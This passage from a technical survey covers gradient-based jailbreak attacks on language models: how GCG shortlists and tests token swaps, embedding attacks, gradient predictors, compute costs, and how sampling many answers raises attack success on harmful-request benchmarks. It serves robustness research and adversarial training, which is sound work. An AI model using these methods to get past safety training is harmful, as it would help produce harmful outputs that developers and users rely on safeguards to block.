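For this L2 attack on Qwen2.5-3B, collecting gradients and fitting the predictor took between 159 and 260 seconds, depending on the training prompts. In the longest case, prediction saved about 0.123 seconds per prompt, so the predictor would have to handle about 2,110 prompts (259.7/0.123) to make up for that time. Ciosek and colleagues report break-even points from 1,280 to 2,113 prompts. Their largest test set for this model had 294 prompts, on which the predictor saved only about 36 seconds.

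These figures count prompts attacked, whether or not the attack succeeds. With a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, an attacker would expect 126 successes on Qwen3-4B from exact one-step gradients and 68 from predicted ones. The higher speed helps only if there are more prompts to try.

One option is to try the faster attack first and use exact gradients only on the prompts where it fails. This saves time only if the faster attack's success rate is higher than its time per prompt divided by the exact attack's. On Qwen3-4B that ratio is 5.1/60.5, or 8.4%, and the success rate is 6.8%, so the combination would take slightly longer than using exact gradients on every prompt. For AdvGAN followed by an optimisation attack, the ratio is about one in a million, so trying AdvGAN first would almost always save time.

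The published speeds also leave out the time to generate the model's answer and judge whether it is harmful. If this takes t seconds per prompt on Qwen3-4B, exact gradients give 0.126/(0.196 + t) successes per second and predicted gradients give 0.068/(0.0165 + t). Exact gradients give more successes per second once t exceeds about 0.19 seconds. Predicted gradients could therefore lose their entire advantage for anyone who has to check every result, but they would keep it for a trainer who only needs altered inputs.

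A change to the model can also make the predictor useless before it has saved as much time as it took to build. Ciosek and colleagues fit each predictor to a particular model, layer, objective and kind of prompt, and warn that it may need refitting when any of these changes. If a predictor needs 2,000 prompts to break even and the developer updates the model after 1,000, the predictor has taken more time than it saved. Adversarial training is the extreme case, because the weights change after every minibatch. Baluja and Fischer proposed replacing each generator during training once its examples stopped working, but did not test the idea.

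In one test, a predictor fitted to JailbreakBench succeeded on 20.7% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 12.6% for one fitted to HarmBench itself, although the first predictor's predictions were less accurate. On the JailbreakBench prompts, the predictor fitted to JailbreakBench did better.

### Predictions that an exact test can correct

Gradient prediction was much less damaging to the attack's effectiveness when it was used only to make a shortlist. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), covered in the next section, adds a string of tokens to the prompt and replaces them one at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Ciosek's group predicted the gradient and left the rest of the attack unchanged, so a poor replacement on the shortlist does little harm as long as some good ones remain.

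| Model and prompts | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

The differences between exact and predicted gradients are within the statistical uncertainty. On Qwen3-4B, attacks using either kind succeeded on about 5% of the HarmBench prompts and none of the JailbreakBench ones. Where the attacks worked at all, predicted gradients increased successes per second by a factor of 2 to 2.4. The gain is smaller than for the one-step attacks because testing the proposals still takes many forward passes.

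The random tokens were not tested for their exact loss, so the comparison shows only that arbitrary text is not enough. A fairer control would test random replacements and keep the one with the lowest loss. This would show how much the predicted gradient contributes to the search.

Preparation again took more computation than the predictor could save on the test set. For HarmBench, the group fitted the predictor to 16,640 examples, each of which needed its own exact gradient. The ordinary attack, at 25 steps per prompt, would have needed only 8,000 gradients for all 320 test prompts.

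## 2023 to 2026: gradient search over text and its computing cost

An attack on an image can follow the gradient because pixel values can change by small amounts. A language model's input is a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more, and there are no valid inputs between one token and another. An attacker can still compute the gradient but cannot simply take a step along it.

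### Why a small step reaches no other token

The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and backpropagation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to that embedding, just as it does for pixels. But almost none of the points near an embedding are embeddings of other tokens, so if the attacker moves an embedding slightly and rounds it to the nearest token, the result is usually the original token.

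*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lets each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. If the embeddings of unrelated tokens are roughly perpendicular, two of average length are about 141% of that length apart, so replacing one token with another moves the embedding 14 to 28 times as far as these perturbations allow.

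An attacker who controls the model's internals can skip the rounding and feed in the altered embeddings directly. The image methods then work almost unchanged, and Xhonneux and colleagues use ten signed gradient steps. The altered embeddings don't correspond to text that anyone could type, so, as Ciosek and colleagues point out, they cannot serve directly as an attack on tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) describes two kinds of system where an outsider might still reach the embedding layer: those that insert retrieved documents as embeddings, and those that convert images into embeddings alongside the text.

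Fort also measured how much more control an attacker gains by changing embeddings instead of tokens. On a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker could dictate one token of output by setting about 1/24 of the numbers in one token's embedding. An attacker who could only replace tokens had to replace about eight to get the same result. Fort attributes this to the small amount of information in a token. A choice among 50,000 tokens holds fewer than 16 bits, while an embedding of 512 sixteen-bit numbers holds 8,192. The two attacks had similar strength per bit of input.

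### The gradient as a shortlist

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on tokens. It replaces the tokens it has added to the prompt one at a time, looking for text that makes a chosen reply more likely. If g is the gradient of the loss for that reply with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated effect of a replacement there is

change in loss ≈ g·(e_new − e_old),

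where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. One backward pass gives g at every position, and dot products with the embedding table then give an estimate for every possible replacement. For 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is a million estimates. Exact values would take a million forward passes.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same shortcut outside attacks, to estimate how much each token of an answer contributes to the answer's reward score. This takes one backward pass instead of a forward pass for every token.

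A GCG step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient and shortlist the replacements with the lowest estimated loss.
2. Draw a random sample from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on each sampled replacement and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.

The estimate dates from HotFlip, a 2018 attack. HotFlip tested only one candidate per iteration, according to *GlitchMiner* (2024). Later methods test more because the estimate is unreliable. For example, an attack on translation systems in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) computes the true loss for the 50 most promising tokens at each position.

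### Where the estimate goes wrong

On a smooth function, the error of a first-order estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance, so doubling the length of a jump doubles the predicted change but quadruples the error. Units that switch on or off along the way add more error.

The two-input network from the first section shows both kinds of error that can occur in a shortlist. Suppose the current token's embedding is (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 4 and its gradient is (2, −2). The attacker wants the lowest score and can choose from three replacement tokens.

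| Embedding of the new token | Estimated score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (−2, 2) | −4 | 0 |
| (1.4, 1.4) | 4 | −1.4 |

The second token has the best estimate, but the first unit switches off partway through the change to that token. The second unit is already off, so the score stops at zero. Only the third token flips the class, but its estimated change is zero. Testing all three tokens would find it, but a shortlist of two would leave it out.

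Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked the estimate on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, which helps researchers work out what the feature represents, rather than to attack the model. For 50 features, they went back to saved points in earlier searches and tried new replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the estimate ranked highest. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

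The even spread was found only among the 1,024 tokens already on the shortlist. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates produced more improvements. The gradient estimate can therefore narrow down a large vocabulary, but it is poor at identifying the best token.

The search also gets stuck. Runs from the same starting text often ended at very different activations, with a median spread of 0.20 times the highest activation found in ordinary text. GCG beat BEAST, which uses only forward passes, on 56.4% of 486 features, and a hybrid of the two beat GCG on 70.4%. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made GCG's results worse.

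*GlitchMiner*, which looks for tokens that a model handles wrongly, searches only among nearby tokens, where the estimate is more accurate. This leaves fewer tokens to choose from at each step.

### The arithmetic of one step

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, counted the operations in several attacks. They used a common rule of thumb, that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token in a forward pass and 4N in a backward pass. (The second figure includes weight gradients, which an attack can skip.)

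Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 7.5 billion parameters outside its embedding table. Writing a 256-token answer therefore takes 256 × 2 × 7.5 billion operations, or about 3.8 × 10¹². An average GCG step took 3.3 × 10¹⁴, about 87 times as many. (The paper's main text gives a ratio of 92 without naming the model.)

Almost all of this computation goes into testing candidates. The step takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass over 22,000 tokens, or about 43 tokens for each of its 512 candidates. One forward pass over the whole prompt took 3.2 × 10¹² operations. Computing a gradient over the full prompt would take three times as many, which is only about 3% of the step.

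Methods without gradients also need many forward passes, and their steps are not always cheaper:

| Method | How it finds new prompts | Operations per step | Equivalent number of 256-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | a second model rewrites the prompt | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 26 |
| BEAST | beam search, forward passes only | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 58 |
| GCG | gradient shortlist, then exact tests | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 87 |
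| AutoDAN | genetic search, with a model rewording prompts | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 421 |

An attack's running time is not proportional to its operation count. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with a predicted one, the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so the backward pass must have taken at least a third of the running time in their set-up. The backward pass may take this long because a graphics card tests a large batch of candidates more efficiently than it computes a gradient for a single prompt.

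A complete GCG search takes hundreds of steps. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the original attack used 513,000 model evaluations over two models, which matches 500 steps with 512 candidates and one gradient per step on each model. The paper says GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, for which one to five gradients can be enough. This compares a long text search with the fastest image attacks. The longest Carlini–Wagner search used a similar number of passes, 400,000 for a single image, although each pass through a language model usually takes far more arithmetic.

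The difference in computation matters most in adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their ten-step embedding attack with R2D2, a training method that uses GCG. Generating one R2D2 example took about 128.5 times as much computation as generating one with the embedding attack, and the whole training run took 299 times as much. The first ratio matches five GCG steps of 514 passes each, compared with 20 passes for the whole embedding attack. A full GCG search of 500 steps would take 12,850 times as much computation as the embedding attack.

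Training on embedding attacks also made the models substantially harder to attack with tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on only 40 harmful requests because token attacks took so much computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still cite the computation token attacks require as the reason for training on embeddings instead.

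### More search or more answers

An image classifier gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually draws its answer at random. A prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This gives the attacker a second use for the compute budget. Suppose p is 1% and enough compute remains for 174 answers, which gives an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker could give up 87 of those answers to run one more search step, but this improves the odds only if the step raises p above 1.99%, almost double.

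The standard GCG procedure draws a single answer from the model after the search ends. Beyer and colleagues ran the search for 250 steps, which take as much arithmetic as generating about 22,000 answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard procedure succeeded on 32% of 100 harmful requests. Drawing 50 answers instead of one raised the rate to 65%, and the additional answers took less arithmetic than one search step.

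Beyer and colleagues found that, across the attacks they tested, moving compute from search to sampling could cut the total needed for a given level of harm by up to two orders of magnitude. The best split used 100 to 200 sampled answers to match the harm from the standard procedure, and more for higher targets.

Repeated sampling gives the judge, the model that decides whether an answer is harmful, more chances to label a harmless answer as harmful. Human reviewers confirmed only 59% of the harmful verdicts they checked from single answers, and 54% of those from runs with only one such verdict. After correcting for these errors, Beyer and colleagues still estimated a higher success rate with 50 answers (62%) than with one (25%).

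Search still raises the success rate on models with stronger defences. On a version of Llama 2 7B trained to recover after starting a harmful answer, sampling 1,000 answers to each unaltered request succeeded on 9% of requests. GCG followed by 50 answers per request succeeded on 37%, but used roughly 20 times as much arithmetic. The search worked mainly by reducing refusals. Among the remaining answers, the share that was highly harmful barely changed on most models.

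Sampling requires less arithmetic than GCG but may not take less time. A model generates an answer one token at a time, while a GCG step can test its candidates in parallel, so sampling is fast only if the attacker generates many answers at once.

### Robustness measured by the compute an attack needs

Image researchers compare attacks at a fixed perturbation size. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that limiting perturbation size makes little sense for text, because nobody checks whether a prompt looks normal, and proposed limiting the number of model evaluations instead. But evaluating a large model takes more arithmetic than evaluating a small one, and the steps of different attacks are not comparable.

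In June 2026, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed counting operations. They took the idea from cryptography, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. For GCG, they count each step as

(128 + 3)·2N·L_s + 2N·L_a + 2N_J·L_J.

The first term covers 128 candidates and a gradient, counted as three forward passes, on a search text of L_s tokens. The second covers the model's answer, of length L_a. The third covers a judge with N_J parameters that reads L_J tokens. An attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates needs only the last two terms, and PAIR adds a term for the model that rewrites the prompt.

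Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack ran for up to ten steps and stopped at its first success. They plotted the share of successful attacks against the average number of operations used per request. The table gives that average, in trillions of operations, when half of the HarmBench attacks had succeeded. Tulu 3 is an open model with published versions from successive stages of training.

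| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
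| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Where GCG reached the halfway point, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many operations as templates and 1.3 to 10 times as many as PAIR. The results also show that robustness to one attack is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Extra safety training cut PAIR's success rate within ten steps on Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used natural-language prompts, which look nothing like the token sequences GCG finds.

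The absolute numbers may be unreliable because they do not fit the formula. With the lengths in the paper, the judge alone should take at least 29 trillion operations per step, which is more than many of the totals in the table. The ratios are more reliable, but they would shrink if all of the judge's operations were added to every attack. By the formula, the judge also accounts for most of the computation in a template attack, although a real attacker could read the answers instead of running the judge.

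GCG took 20 times as many operations on the 7B Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5B one, partly because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass takes about 15 times as much arithmetic. Beyer and colleagues divide by the number of parameters when they compare models, so that small models don't look weak just because each pass takes less arithmetic. The larger model also resisted GCG somewhat better, with an attack success rate of 73% within ten steps, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

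The GCG search was also very short. It ran ten steps of 128 candidates, or 1,280 tests, compared with 256,000 per model in the original attack. A longer search might have reached the halfway point on the models where this one failed, but it would have required much more computation.

Compute to success is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to break a model, just as the smallest perturbation an optimiser finds for an image is an upper bound on the smallest that would work. A better attack, or a better split of compute between searching and sampling, can lower the figure without any change to the model.
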